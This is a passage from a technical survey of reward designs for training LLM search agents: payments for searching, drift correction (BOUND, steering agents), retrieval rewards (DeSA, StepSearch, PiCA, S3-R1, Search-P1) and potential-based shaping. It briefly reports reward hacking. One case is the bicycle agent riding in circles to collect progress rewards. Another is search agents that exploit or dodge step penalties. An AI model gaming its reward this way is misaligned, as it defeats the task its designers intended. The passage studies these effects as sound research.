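Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG-R1*, tried to encourage repeated searching without paying for endless calls. Their agent searches a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, as well as ordinary text. They argue that a single payment for searching tends to produce exactly one search, while a full payment for every search produces unnecessary ones. Their compromise pays a total of

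R_n = R_0 × (1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1))

for *n* searches. With R_0 and k both set to 0.5, the first search earns 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, so the total never reaches 1.

This payment applies only in the middle of training, after the model has learned the format from examples. The final stage replaces it with a score that favors correct answers with fewer searches:

r = F1 × 2 × e^(−0.1n)

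Under this rule, another search raises the expected score only if it raises the expected F1 by more than about 10.5% of its current value. A correct answer scores highest when the agent doesn't search at all. In the three-hop example, if each answer is either fully right or fully wrong, the expected score would be 0.30 for a guess and about 0.09 for a full search, so this score alone would push an agent further towards guessing.

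Yu and colleagues removed each reward in turn from the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives token F1 as a percentage and the average number of searches.

| Version | HotpotQA F1 | HotpotQA searches | MuSiQue F1 | MuSiQue searches | 2Wiki F1 | 2Wiki searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 38.00 | 1.94 | 20.06 | 2.36 | 32.24 | 2.05 |
| No search payment | 33.92 | 1.77 | 14.48 | 2.22 | 31.55 | 1.75 |
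| No cost-aware answer score | 28.36 | 2.33 | 19.82 | 2.80 | 22.16 | 2.36 |
| Neither | 33.34 | 1.83 | 15.32 | 2.26 | 28.94 | 1.94 |

The version that rewarded searching but had no cost-aware score searched the most. It was also the least accurate on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, but on MuSiQue, where questions can need up to four hops, it beat the version with neither reward by 4.5 points. However, the cost-aware score is the method's only reward for a correct answer, so removing it may have done more than remove the penalty for extra searches.

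The search reward did help when the agent later trained on its answers as well. On MuSiQue, including it raised F1 by 5.6 points but added only 0.14 searches per question. The extra searches alone could explain that gain only if about 40% of them turned a completely wrong answer into a fully correct one. That seems unlikely for an agent with an F1 of only 20%, so the reward probably changed more than the number of searches.

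## How agents lose sight of the original question

An agent can search many times and still answer a different question from the one it was given. In search drift, each query makes sense given what the agent has just read, but the queries gradually move away from the original question. *BOUND* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms of drift and trains a small model to correct them. Another approach adds a second model that monitors the search and intervenes. Both approaches raise accuracy, but there is little evidence that final-answer rewards cause drift.

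### Three forms of drift

In wrong-anchor drift, the agent builds its later queries around the wrong person or thing. Philipp Lenard did experiments on the photoelectric effect, but he won the 1905 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on cathode rays. A search for the photoelectric effect and the Nobel Prize can easily return a passage about him. An agent that misses the distinction looks up where Lenard studied and may answer "Heidelberg".

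In constraint drift, the agent drops one of the question's conditions. The Einstein question includes the reason for the prize, and without that reason any physics laureate would fit. In a real example from Niu and colleagues, a model had to find a video game released between 2001 and 2007 that also met conditions on its developer and publisher. The model left the dates out of its queries and answered *It Takes Two*, which came out in 2021.

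In local-topic drift, the agent pursues a related subject instead of the original question. It might read about the history of the photoelectric effect, keep searching that topic, and never search for the physicist's education.

Drift can also start when an agent merges two hops into one query. In an example from *Plan Before Search* (2026), an agent had to find which club the 2007 winner of the Ballon d'Or, a football award, played for in 2012. It put both years into a single query, which returned pages about the 2011 and 2012 awards. It then settled on Lionel Messi, although Kaká had won in 2007.

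### How one wrong passage shapes the next query

Suppose the agent's first query on the Einstein question is "photoelectric effect Nobel Prize physicist", and the top passage describes Lenard. The agent writes "The physicist is Philipp Lenard" in its reasoning. This sentence stays in the context and influences everything the agent writes afterwards.

The agent next searches for "Philipp Lenard education" and gets three passages about Lenard. The context now mentions Lenard many times and may not mention Einstein at all. The new passages are unlikely to expose the mistake, because the agent has stopped searching for who won the prize. One more query confirms that Lenard earned a doctorate in Heidelberg, and the agent answers.

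A final-answer reward can't penalize the mistake separately, because every step in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the agent later corrects itself and answers "Zurich", training can reinforce its mistaken searches about Lenard.

A relevance score for each query can miss the error too. The query "Philipp Lenard education" is clear, and its results match it exactly. A passage about a Nobel laureate who worked on the photoelectric effect and went to university in Heidelberg also looks relevant to the original question. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) describes the same problem in searches over knowledge graphs, where wrong evidence can look credible and the wrong entity then misdirects later retrieval. A score can catch the error only if it measures whether the results meet the question's conditions or provide the evidence needed to answer it.

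### How often searches drift

Nobody has a good estimate of how often search agents drift from the original question. Niu and colleagues inspected 50 steps from their agent's rollouts by hand and judged that the search had drifted, or was at risk of drifting, in 13 of them (26%). But they drew the steps from those they had used to build training data, so this figure isn't an estimate for ordinary searches.

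*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of 1,243 failed rollouts from eight openly available models. Annotators marked the earliest decisive error in each. Drift isn't one of the error categories, but some are similar. In 19.1% of failures, the agent accepted an answer that broke a condition of the question, even though it had the information to notice. In 11.3%, it attached a fact to the wrong person or thing. The largest category, at 27.2%, is poor handling of candidate answers, which includes settling too early on one that fits only some of the clues. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often agents drift overall.

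After the decisive error, the agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls. To test whether an agent could recover, Liang and colleagues resumed 213 failed Kimi K2.6 runs from around the point of error. The model answered 37 correctly when given an instruction specific to the error, but only 12 when given a general reminder to reconsider. It answered 20 correctly when it started from scratch. The gap between 12 and 20 is small, but it is consistent with the idea that the text already in the context makes it harder for the agent to correct its mistake.

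The distance between an agent's first and last queries is easier to measure than drift. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that this distance grew in all three research agents tested when users left a great deal out of their questions. But distance alone doesn't show drift, because on some questions, such as the Einstein one, the last query should differ from the first.

### BOUND's brief

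In BOUND, a student model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, first attempts the training questions on its own. At each step, it can continue searching, reroute the search, or answer. A larger teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then looks for steps at which the student went wrong.

The teacher then goes through each rollout step by step. Before judging a step, it writes a brief with five fields, using only the question, the earlier actions and the evidence the student had at that point. The entries below are an invented example of a brief written after the student has read about Lenard.

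| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original search target | The city where the physicist studied |
| Key constraints | Won the Nobel Prize for explaining the photoelectric effect |
| Confirmed evidence | Lenard did experiments on the effect and won for work on cathode rays |
| Missing information | Who won the prize for explaining the effect |
| Drift status | At risk: the search is turning to Lenard |

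Without the brief, the teacher would read the same misleading context as the student and might make the same mistake. The first two fields restate what the question asked.

This reminder should come from the question, not from the agent's earlier conclusions. In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), researchers planted a wrong entity at the start of some business-software tasks. Making the agents stick to the first entity they had chosen tripled wrong actions, from 907 to 2,746. Having a second model reread the original instruction cut wrong actions by 79%.

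### From a judgement to a preference pair

The teacher uses the brief to check whether the student's next move, such as a search for "Philipp Lenard education", contains a specific error that the teacher can reliably correct. It doesn't see what the search returned, what happened later or whether the final answer was right, so a good search doesn't get a penalty just because the rollout failed. If several moves seem equally reasonable, the teacher makes no correction.

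When the teacher finds an error in a failed rollout, it writes a better move for the same point. Here it might redirect the search to "Nobel Prize awarded for explaining the photoelectric effect". The correction and the student's original move form a preference pair, with the correction preferred.

Successful rollouts provide a different kind of pair. At the first point where the student gives a correct answer that the evidence supports, the teacher writes a plausible but unnecessary search, and the pair favors the answer over the search. This targets over-search, as in the case Chen and colleagues found, where further searching led an agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

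Automatic checks then remove malformed pairs, pairs that differ only in wording, and any that reveal the brief. Niu and colleagues ended up with 2,424 pairs from 983 questions.

### Direct preference optimisation

BOUND trains the student on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a reward function nor new rollouts during training. For a context x, a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected continuation y⁻, let

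m = ln[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − ln[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]

loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^(−βm))]

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The number m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred continuation and away from the rejected one. The constant β, which is 0.1 in BOUND, controls how strongly the loss responds to that shift.

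At the start the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the correction and halves the probability of the search for Lenard's education, m rises to about 1.39 and the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it can fall even if both continuations become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

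Both continuations follow the same context, so each pair trains the student on a single decision. After training, the student searches without the teacher or the brief.

### BOUND's results

The best-controlled comparison is with a copy of the student trained to imitate the teacher's complete rollouts, with the same training questions, teacher, starting model and retriever. The tests were Bamboogle and BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents and 830 questions. The table also includes three versions of BOUND, each with one part removed. All figures are percentages.

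| Training | Bamboogle exact match | BrowseComp-Plus accuracy | BrowseComp-Plus recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| Imitation of full rollouts | 36.8 | 24.8 | 30.4 |
| BOUND without the brief | 36.8 | 21.2 | 24.6 |
| BOUND without reroute examples | 37.6 | 21.2 | 26.4 |
| BOUND without passage removal | 38.4 | 26.0 | 27.7 |
| BOUND | 42.4 | 29.6 | 32.1 |

BOUND beat imitation by 5.6 points on Bamboogle, but that is only 7 of 125 questions. It also beat imitation by 4.8 points on BrowseComp-Plus, a statistically significant gain of about 40 questions.

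The brief seems essential. Without it, BOUND did no better than imitation on Bamboogle and worse on BrowseComp-Plus. The brief also helped with a different teacher, Qwen3-32B, raising BrowseComp-Plus accuracy from 19.8% to 24.3%. In the hand inspection of 50 steps, it reduced the teacher's false alarms about drift from four to one, but the number of real cases the teacher missed rose from one to two.

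When the student reroutes, the software deletes passages from the previous search that have little in common with the new query. Turning off this passage removal lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score by 3.6 points, which suggests that leftover passages mislead the agent. But the student's training rollouts had used passage removal, so part of the drop may come from the change in conditions.

Niu and colleagues also compared BOUND with five other trained agents on six benchmarks. BOUND had the highest exact-match score on all but 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it scored 47.7% and R1-Searcher scored 48.9%. Four of the other agents use an older 7-billion-parameter model, and the fifth, ORBIT-4B, was trained on different questions. The comparison therefore can't show whether BOUND's preference pairs work better than a final-answer reward would on the same model and questions.

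They also did not count how often the student drifted before and after training. For each form of drift, they give one example in which BOUND succeeded and the imitation-trained model failed. The evidence that BOUND reduces drift therefore consists of these examples, the higher scores and the tests with parts removed.

### A second model that steers the search

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, leave the search agent unchanged and train another model to supervise it. They describe drift as a temporary subgoal displacing the overall goal. In one example, the agent's first search identifies the actress it needs, but it runs three more searches on the same film. In a team of agents, a verifier can drift by repeatedly rejecting correct answers, because its job is to find faults.

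The supervisor, called a steering agent, is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reads the question and the search history. Before each action, it makes a quick yes-or-no judgement about whether that action is likely to affect the outcome. The software turns the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a priority. If the priority is high enough, the steering agent usually reasons at length and writes a short note, such as a specific query to run. The search agent sees the note for one action only. In tests, the judgement took about 0.3 seconds and a note took about 30 seconds.

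To train the steering agent, Shen and colleagues take a point from an earlier rollout and have it write four different notes. The search agent then finishes the question twice after each note and twice without one. If R_j is the average reward after note *j*, and b is the average reward without a note, the note's advantage is

A_j = (R_j − mean(R_1, …, R_4, b)) / std(R_1, …, R_4, b)

Suppose the four notes lead to average rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the search agent earns 0 without a note. The mean of these five rewards is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the notes get advantages of +1.75, +0.5, −0.75 and −0.75.

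The quick judgement learns to rank points by the average size of R_j − b, ignoring its sign, so a point ranks highly if notes there change the outcome for better or worse. The steering agent therefore learns where a note would matter, which may not be where the search has drifted.

The reward is the token F1 of the final answer, or 0 if any of the search agent's turns is malformed. Although the reward depends only on the final answer and the format, the steering agent still learns from it to improve searches midway. Training differs from ordinary GRPO by comparing several notes written at the same point, which requires ten partial rollouts per point.

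The table gives average token F1, in percent, over seven benchmarks. The search agent is always the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. For comparison, Shen and colleagues also had the supervisor write a plan before the search or check the answer afterwards.

| Supervision | Before training the supervisor | After training the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | not applicable |
| Plan before the search | 43.7 | 45.9 |
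| Check after the answer | 41.6 | 44.9 |
| Notes during the search | 44.5 | 49.4 |

The trained steering agent raised F1 by 6.7 points while writing fewer than one note per question on average. It also raised F1 for search agents it had never supervised, by 15.8 points for Llama 3.1 and 5.9 for Phi-4. On FRAMES, whose questions each have several conditions, it raised accuracy on the live web from 26.5% to 36.3%. On another web benchmark, xBench-DeepSearch, average accuracy stayed at 49.5%.

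In a team of five agents, writing notes whenever one agent passed its work to another raised F1 by 5.3 points. An untrained supervisor in the same role lowered it by 7.1 points.

Some of the gain may have little to do with drift, because the supervisor is a newer and stronger model than the search agent and its notes can name the exact query to run. The gain reached 17.1 points at the highest rate of intervention, but at that rate the supervisor was directing much of the search. Shen and colleagues, like Niu and colleagues, didn't measure how often the search agent drifted with and without help.

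### Whether the training reward causes drift

None of these studies changes the training reward and then counts how often the agent drifts, so there is no direct evidence that final-answer rewards cause drift. Drift also happens without those rewards. In the steering experiments, Shen and colleagues used a general-purpose model as the search agent and did not train it to search. The failures in Niu and colleagues' examples came from a model trained to imitate a teacher.

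Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, studied drift without training any model. They gave a GPT-4o-mini agent a list of the question's open sub-questions, which it updated after each search. It could answer once every item was closed, or give a partial answer if its search budget ran out. The retriever and documents stayed the same, so any needed passage that the list helped the agent find was already retrievable.

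With the list, the number of wrong answers with a needed passage missing fell from 382 to 234 on 1,000 MuSiQue questions. The real improvement is probably smaller, because Wei and colleagues counted a failure as a reasoning error if the agent closed a sub-question without the necessary evidence, and their percentages imply about 89 more reasoning errors with the list. The result on 2WikiMultiHopQA is clearer. The list raised accuracy from 59.8% to 74.3%, while the agent read about the same amount of retrieved text.

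Long contexts may contribute to drift. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of agents that stray from their assigned goals, found signs that models become more prone to pattern-matching as their context grows. The content of the context also matters. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents in a stock-trading simulation usually kept to their goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when their context showed a weaker agent doing so. Neither study involved search. Among the six search agents that Liu and colleagues compared, average context size was almost unrelated to accuracy.

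A weak retriever can start the drift by returning Lenard before Einstein, but retrieval can't explain all the differences between agents. The six agents in that comparison used the same retriever, yet their average recall of gold documents ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%.

Larger models drift too. GLM 5.1, the most accurate of the six, had to name the official bird of a state that borders a region of a neighboring country. The correct answer was Idaho's mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 took the clue to mean that the state could be outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and explained away every clue that didn't fit.

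Final-answer rewards may still do little to remove existing drift. Jayadas and colleagues trained their 0.8-billion-parameter model with three such rewards, and under all three its main problem was still failing to identify the bridge entity. However, a model that small might struggle with bridge entities under any reward.

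## Rewards for finding the needed evidence

An agent that finds every document it needs and then misreads the last one gets the same exact-match score as an agent that guesses wrong without searching. To tell them apart, designers can reward retrieval itself. Wang and colleagues, who had counted faulty searches in agents trained on exact match alone, did this with a method called DeSA. It trains the agent in two stages. The first stage ignores the agent's answer and uses only

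R_recall = 1 if an accepted answer appears in the retrieved text, otherwise 0

This is the same check they had used to measure recall. The second stage continues training that model, with exact match as the only reward.

Suppose an agent retrieves a passage about Einstein's studies in Zurich but answers "Bern". It earns 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. The recall reward is still one score per rollout, so a useless query gets the same credit as the useful ones in the same rollout. It also has the weaknesses of any text check. For a yes-or-no question, for example, almost any page contains the answer's text.

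Apart from the two stages, the training closely follows the Search-R1 recipe. Over seven benchmarks, DeSA averaged 36.3% exact match with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 33.6% for training with an exact-match reward alone. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 41.8%, compared with 39.6%. Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, accounts for about 1.6 points of the smaller model's 2.7-point gain, and that model did worse than the baseline on Natural Questions. The larger model's gain is more reliable because it appears on every benchmark except Bamboogle.

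Wang and colleagues also tried other ways of using the retrieval signal with the smaller model.

| Reward | Average exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact match only | 33.6 |
| One stage, half recall and half exact match | 35.0 |
| Two stages, with 0.2 off for faulty searches in the first | 34.7 |
| Two stages, the first rewarding the share of passages that contain the answer | 35.4 |
| Two stages, plain recall first (DeSA) | 36.3 |

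They conclude that mixing the two rewards confuses the agent. The evidence is thin, since the gap between the mixed reward and DeSA is 1.3 points and Bamboogle accounts for over 40% of it. The mixed reward beat exact match alone, whereas Jin and colleagues' small retrieval bonus mostly lowered accuracy. But that bonus applied only to wrong answers and was at most a fraction of the reward for a correct answer.

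DeSA reduced the share of rollouts with a missing, repeated or malformed search from 23.36% to 6.96%. The rate was 14.60% at the end of the first stage, so about half of the reduction came during the second stage, when the agent received no reward for retrieval. Recall also rose slightly in that stage. An exact-match reward can therefore improve an agent's searching, at least once the agent already searches reasonably well.

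### When recall rises and answers get worse

The first stage has to be short, because exact match rose until about step 50 and then dropped abruptly while recall kept improving. The recall reward doesn't discourage this, since an agent that retrieves the answer and then writes nonsense still gets a reward of 1.

Wang and colleagues therefore switch to the second stage just before the drop. When they switched at step 100 or 200 instead, the agent needed much more training to recover its ability to answer, and the second stage was less stable. So they have to monitor exact match to know when to end the first stage, even though that stage doesn't train on it.

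### Crediting each search for new evidence

In *StepSearch*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reward each search instead of the whole rollout. This requires knowing what each search should have found. They started from MuSiQue, whose questions are already divided into sub-questions, and had GPT-4o refine the sub-questions and write several search queries for each. They sent these queries to several search engines and kept those that returned valid results from at least half of the engines. This left about 60,000 reference queries.

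StepSearch uses reference queries in a reward given at the end of the rollout. For each sub-question, it takes the highest token F1 between any of the agent's queries and any of the reference queries, and averages these scores. If the reference query is "Albert Einstein education", the query "Albert Einstein university education" scores 0.86. "Where did Einstein study" scores only 0.29, although a good retriever might return the same passages. Using several reference queries for each sub-question reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

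The step reward depends on the documents instead of the wording. Each question has *n* gold documents. For each gold document *i*, the software records m_i, the closest match that any search has found so far, starting from 0. After a new search, let c_i be the closest match among the documents it returned. The information gain is

G = (1/n) × [max(c_1 − m_1, 0) + … + max(c_n − m_n, 0)]

The software then updates each record to the larger of m_i and c_i. It measures a match by cosine similarity between word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily, so 1 means the same mix of words and 0 means none in common. A redundancy penalty is then subtracted:

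P = (documents returned that an earlier search had already returned) / (documents returned)

The step reward is G − P. In the invented example below, the Einstein question has two gold documents, one about the prize and one about his education.

| Search | Match with prize document | Match with education document | Gain | Penalty | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobel Prize photoelectric effect physicist" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
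| The same query again | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| "Albert Einstein education" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The first search gains (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45, and the records become 0.8 and 0.1. Repeating the query improves neither record, so the gain is 0. The third search is not penalized for matching the prize document less well than the first did, and it improves the education record by 0.6, for a gain of 0.6 / 2 = 0.3.

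The gains in a rollout add up to at most 1, so the penalty for one fully repeated search is at least as large as the total gain from finding all the evidence. Even a partial overlap can make the reward for a useful search negative. If one of the three passages from the third search had already appeared, the penalty would be 0.33 and the step reward about −0.03, although the question can't be answered without that search.

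### What StepSearch gained

The most useful baselines for StepSearch are the same base models trained by PPO or GRPO on the token F1 of the final answer. Averaged over the four multi-hop benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter StepSearch model scored 36.2% exact match, against 32.2% for PPO and 30.5% for GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 29.4%, against 17.9% for PPO and 21.3% for GRPO.

The comparison with Search-R1 is less clear. The larger StepSearch model beat the published Search-R1 base model by less than one point on average and trailed it by five on HotpotQA. Search-R1 had trained on about 170,000 questions, including some from HotpotQA, while StepSearch had trained on 19,000. But StepSearch's agents also had an advantage, because they trained on a small collection of documents built from MuSiQue and would rarely have met the problem of missing evidence that Zhao and colleagues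 found in the 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

The next table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average exact match after removing parts of the reward.

| Reward | Average exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Full StepSearch | 36.2 |
| Without the reference-query reward | 35.7 |
| Without information gain | 34.0 |
| Without the redundancy penalty | 31.5 |
| Without either step reward | 32.4 |

The reference queries, which took the most work to produce, added only half a point. Rewarding information gain without the penalty was slightly worse than giving no step reward. At 3 billion parameters, however, adding information gain alone to the answer reward brought the average to 29.8%, slightly above the full method, while adding the penalty alone brought it to only 19.0%. An agent rewarded for correct answers to the sub-questions, but not for the documents it retrieved, reached 28.0%.

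In each of these ablations, some intermediate reward helped the small model a great deal, but the results conflict on whether information gain needs the penalty. Each version has one reported score, so some of the conflict could be due to variation between runs.

### Paying for the change in progress

A reward for intermediate steps can change an agent's ultimate goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts the classic example of a simulated bicycle rider whose designers rewarded it for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles because it received a reward whenever it approached the goal and lost nothing when it moved away.

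Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every situation a progress score, called a potential and written Φ, and pays only for the change:

payment = γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Search agents usually train with γ = 1, so this reward is the new score minus the old one.

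Suppose the Einstein question starts with a progress score of 0.2. The score rises to 0.6 when the agent finds Einstein's name and to 0.9 when it finds where he studied. The two searches earn 0.4 and 0.3. When the rollout ends, the score returns to a fixed value of 0, so the last payment is −0.9. The payments add up to

0.4 + 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.2

If an agent guesses immediately, its score goes straight from 0.2 to 0, and it also gets −0.2. An agent that makes progress, loses it on a detour and then recovers gets the same total. Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting score remains. Every rollout on the question therefore gets the same addition, and the best policy is the same as under the answer reward alone, even if the progress scores are wrong.

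The benefit is that a good first query earns a reward immediately instead of after the answer. This helps only if training applies the rewards step by step. If GRPO first added them into one score per rollout, they would have no effect, because subtracting the group average removes anything that every rollout shares.

The guarantee also preserves the faults of the original reward. An answer of "Zurich" recalled from memory still scores the same as one found by two careful searches. The designer has to break the guarantee deliberately to make an agent prefer evidence to memory when both give the right answer.

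### Additions that break the guarantee

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added reward has the same guarantee. A fixed reward for each search lets an agent increase its total reward by searching more, while a fixed penalty favors answering early.

StepSearch's information gain is the change in a progress score, which is the average of the best matches so far. In the Einstein example, the gains of 0.45, 0 and 0.30 add up to 0.75, the average of the final best matches, 0.8 and 0.7. No final term returns the score to a fixed value, so the agent keeps the 0.75 whatever it answers. StepSearch therefore rewards evidence as well as correct answers, as intended. It also subtracts a redundancy penalty that depends on the route the agent takes.

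Rescaling can have the same effect. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HyperGraphPro*, train an agent that searches a graph of linked facts. They find the shortest chains of facts from the entities in the question to the answer, and reward each step by the change in how much of those chains the agent has retrieved. They then subtract the group's average step reward and divide by the standard deviation. If four searches change the coverage by 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, their rewards become +1, +1, −1 and −1. A search that added nothing now gets a penalty instead of zero, so longer rollouts can lose more than they gained. The method scored well, but Park and colleagues also changed the retriever.

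### PiCA's estimate of success

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PiCA*, base their step reward on the probability that a rollout will end in a correct answer. A separate 3-billion-parameter model estimates this probability, f(t), after each step. The potential is its logarithm, so the reward for a step is

r_t = ln f(t) − ln f(t − 1)

A search that raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.4 receives a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69. A search that leaves the estimate unchanged receives 0, and one that halves it receives −0.69. Because the reward depends on the ratio, an increase from 0.1 to 0.2 earns as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8. Early progress on a hard question can therefore earn as much as the final step on an easy one.

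To train the estimating model, Liu and colleagues took about 12,000 questions from the StepSearch data and had DeepSeek-V3 attempt each one five times. A language model compared every step with reference sub-questions and their answers, and marked it as a "pivot step" if it had found the required information. The estimating model learned both to predict whether a rollout would succeed and to give pivot steps a positive reward. The step judgements matched the majority view of five human annotators 91.6% of the time, and 90.5% of the time on rollouts from an agent after 100 training steps.

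PiCA adds a penalty to discourage the agent from collecting step rewards through endless searching. From the third turn on, it subtracts

λ × α^(t − 3)

with λ between 0 and 0.5 and α between 1 and 1.5. If λ is 0.1 and α is 1.5, the third turn costs 0.10 and the fourth 0.15. This breaks the guarantee, because the total now depends on the number of searches. It also falls on searches that a three-hop or four-hop question may need. The published settings list a "baseline step reward" of 0.55 as well, without explaining its role. If the software adds or subtracts it at every step, it would be another departure.

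Even without the penalty, the step rewards sum to ln f(T) − ln f(0), which isn't constant because it depends on f(T), the estimate at the end. If the estimates were perfect, f(T) would be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the step rewards would act as a second, much harsher reward for the final answer. With a learned estimate, they favor rollouts that the estimating model rates highly.

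The table compares PiCA with PPO trained only on the outcome, using average exact match over seven benchmarks. The PPO figures are calculated from the relative gains that Liu and colleagues report.

| Model | PPO (%) | PiCA (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 34.4 | 39.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.2 | 45.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.0 | 42.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 10.2 |

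The gains are consistent across models, but they reflect the combined effect of the step reward for estimated progress and the penalty. Liu and colleagues compared a plain F1 reward, F1 with the penalty, and the full method. They did not train a version with the step reward but no penalty. With the penalty but no step reward, the agent learned faster for about 40 steps, then kept shortening its output to avoid the penalty, and its performance collapsed after step 100. The step reward prevented this, so part of its benefit came from counteracting the penalty.

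The results also depended on the limit on searches, which was four per question. When Liu and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of ten, plain PPO averaged 42.9% and PiCA 45.5%. Raising the limit therefore helped plain PPO about as much as the step reward had under the lower limit, and it narrowed PiCA's lead to 2.6 points. The lead averaged 2.3 points on multi-hop questions and 3.0 on single-hop ones, which is odd for a method meant to help with long chains of searches.

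On three benchmarks that use the live web, PiCA averaged 13.6%, Search-R1 12.9%, and StepSearch 9.1%. StepSearch's lower score suggests that skill at finding MuSiQue's gold documents doesn't transfer well to web pages, though its narrow training set may also have contributed.

### Partial credit for partial evidence

DeSA's recall reward pays nothing for the first hop unless the answer happens to appear. Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S3-R1*, count gold documents instead:

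r = (EM + recall) / 2

where recall covers every search in the rollout. An agent that identifies Einstein, stops there and answers "Berlin" has half the evidence and earns 0.25. If it finds both documents and still answers wrongly, it earns 0.5. A correct guess without any search also earns 0.5, so guesses would have to be right every time just to match an agent that always finds all the evidence and never answers correctly.

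Goel and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new training questions based on the documents behind the 10,000 questions hardest for their agent. They kept a question only if Gemini gave similar answers from the gold documents and from the top 40 results of a simple word-matching search. This check removes questions whose evidence the retriever can't find. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MuSiQue, and the table gives its averages over eight attempts per question.

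| Benchmark | Measure (%) | Search-R1 | New reward | New reward and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Exact match | 25.4 | 31.7 | 34.5 |
| MuSiQue | Recall | 53.8 | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| HotpotQA | Exact match | 29.8 | 44.1 | 48.3 |
| HotpotQA | Recall | 56.3 | 72.1 | 78.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Exact match | 33.8 | 47.5 | 51.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Recall | 73.1 | 77.7 | 83.8 |

The improvement in the "new reward" column is large, but that version also uses different clipping to keep training stable, and the Search-R1 runs were prone to collapse. Deng and colleagues found that stable training can raise accuracy a great deal without any reward for retrieval.

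The new training mainly made the agent find evidence more reliably on a single attempt. The Search-R1 agent could already find most of the same evidence if it tried often enough. When each question was scored by the best of eight attempts, Search-R1's recall on MuSiQue was 69.9% and the full method's was 69.1%. The two were also level on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the full method led by about four points on HotpotQA.

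### Reference routes and their cost

All these rewards need something to compare the search with, and more detailed rewards generally need more of it.

| Method | What it needs beyond the question and its answer |
|---|---|
| DeSA | Nothing |
| S3-R1 | Gold documents |
| StepSearch | Gold documents and reference queries for each sub-question |
| PiCA | Reference sub-questions and answers, about 60,000 labelled rollouts and a second model |
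| HyperGraphPro | A graph of the facts in the corpus |

MuSiQue and HotpotQA supply gold documents, but most questions that people ask a search agent come without them. A developer training an agent on a company's internal files, for example, would have to annotate the evidence by hand or pay for a language model to do it.

A reference-based reward can also penalise a good search that takes a different route. Suppose the Einstein question has two gold documents, but the agent finds everything it needs in one search, in a biography that isn't one of them. S3-R1 gives this search a recall of 0. StepSearch gives partial credit because the biography shares many words with the gold documents, but its reference-query reward still depends on having a query for each sub-question. Under PiCA's labelling instructions, the judge must mark a step as a failure if its query departs significantly from the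 reference sub-questions. PiCA can still reward such a step if its estimate of success rises, though it learned that estimate partly from those labels.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Search-P1*, address this problem directly. A large language model attempts each training question several times, and they distil the correct attempts into a short list of essential steps. The agent writes its own plan before it searches. Another language model then scores the rollout against both:

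S_ref = (reference steps covered / reference steps) × (reference steps covered / searches made)

S_self = plan quality × (own steps completed / own steps planned) × (own steps completed / searches made)

The order of the steps doesn't matter, and the agent gets the higher of S_ref and S_self. Suppose the reference has two steps, and the agent completes a one-step plan with a quality of 1 by finding the biography. If the judge counts this search as covering only one reference step, S_ref is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, but S_self is 1, so the shorter route gets full credit.

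The same rule could reward a shallow search. An agent that plans to look up Einstein and guess the city can also complete its plan perfectly. Only the judge's rating of the plan, which ranges from 0.2 for a bad plan to 1.2 for an excellent one, can keep its path score low. The path score counts for 0.3 of the total reward, compared with 0.6 for the answer, which limits how much the agent can gain this way. When Xia and colleagues gave the path more weight, path scores improved while accuracy fell, much as in DeSA's first stage.

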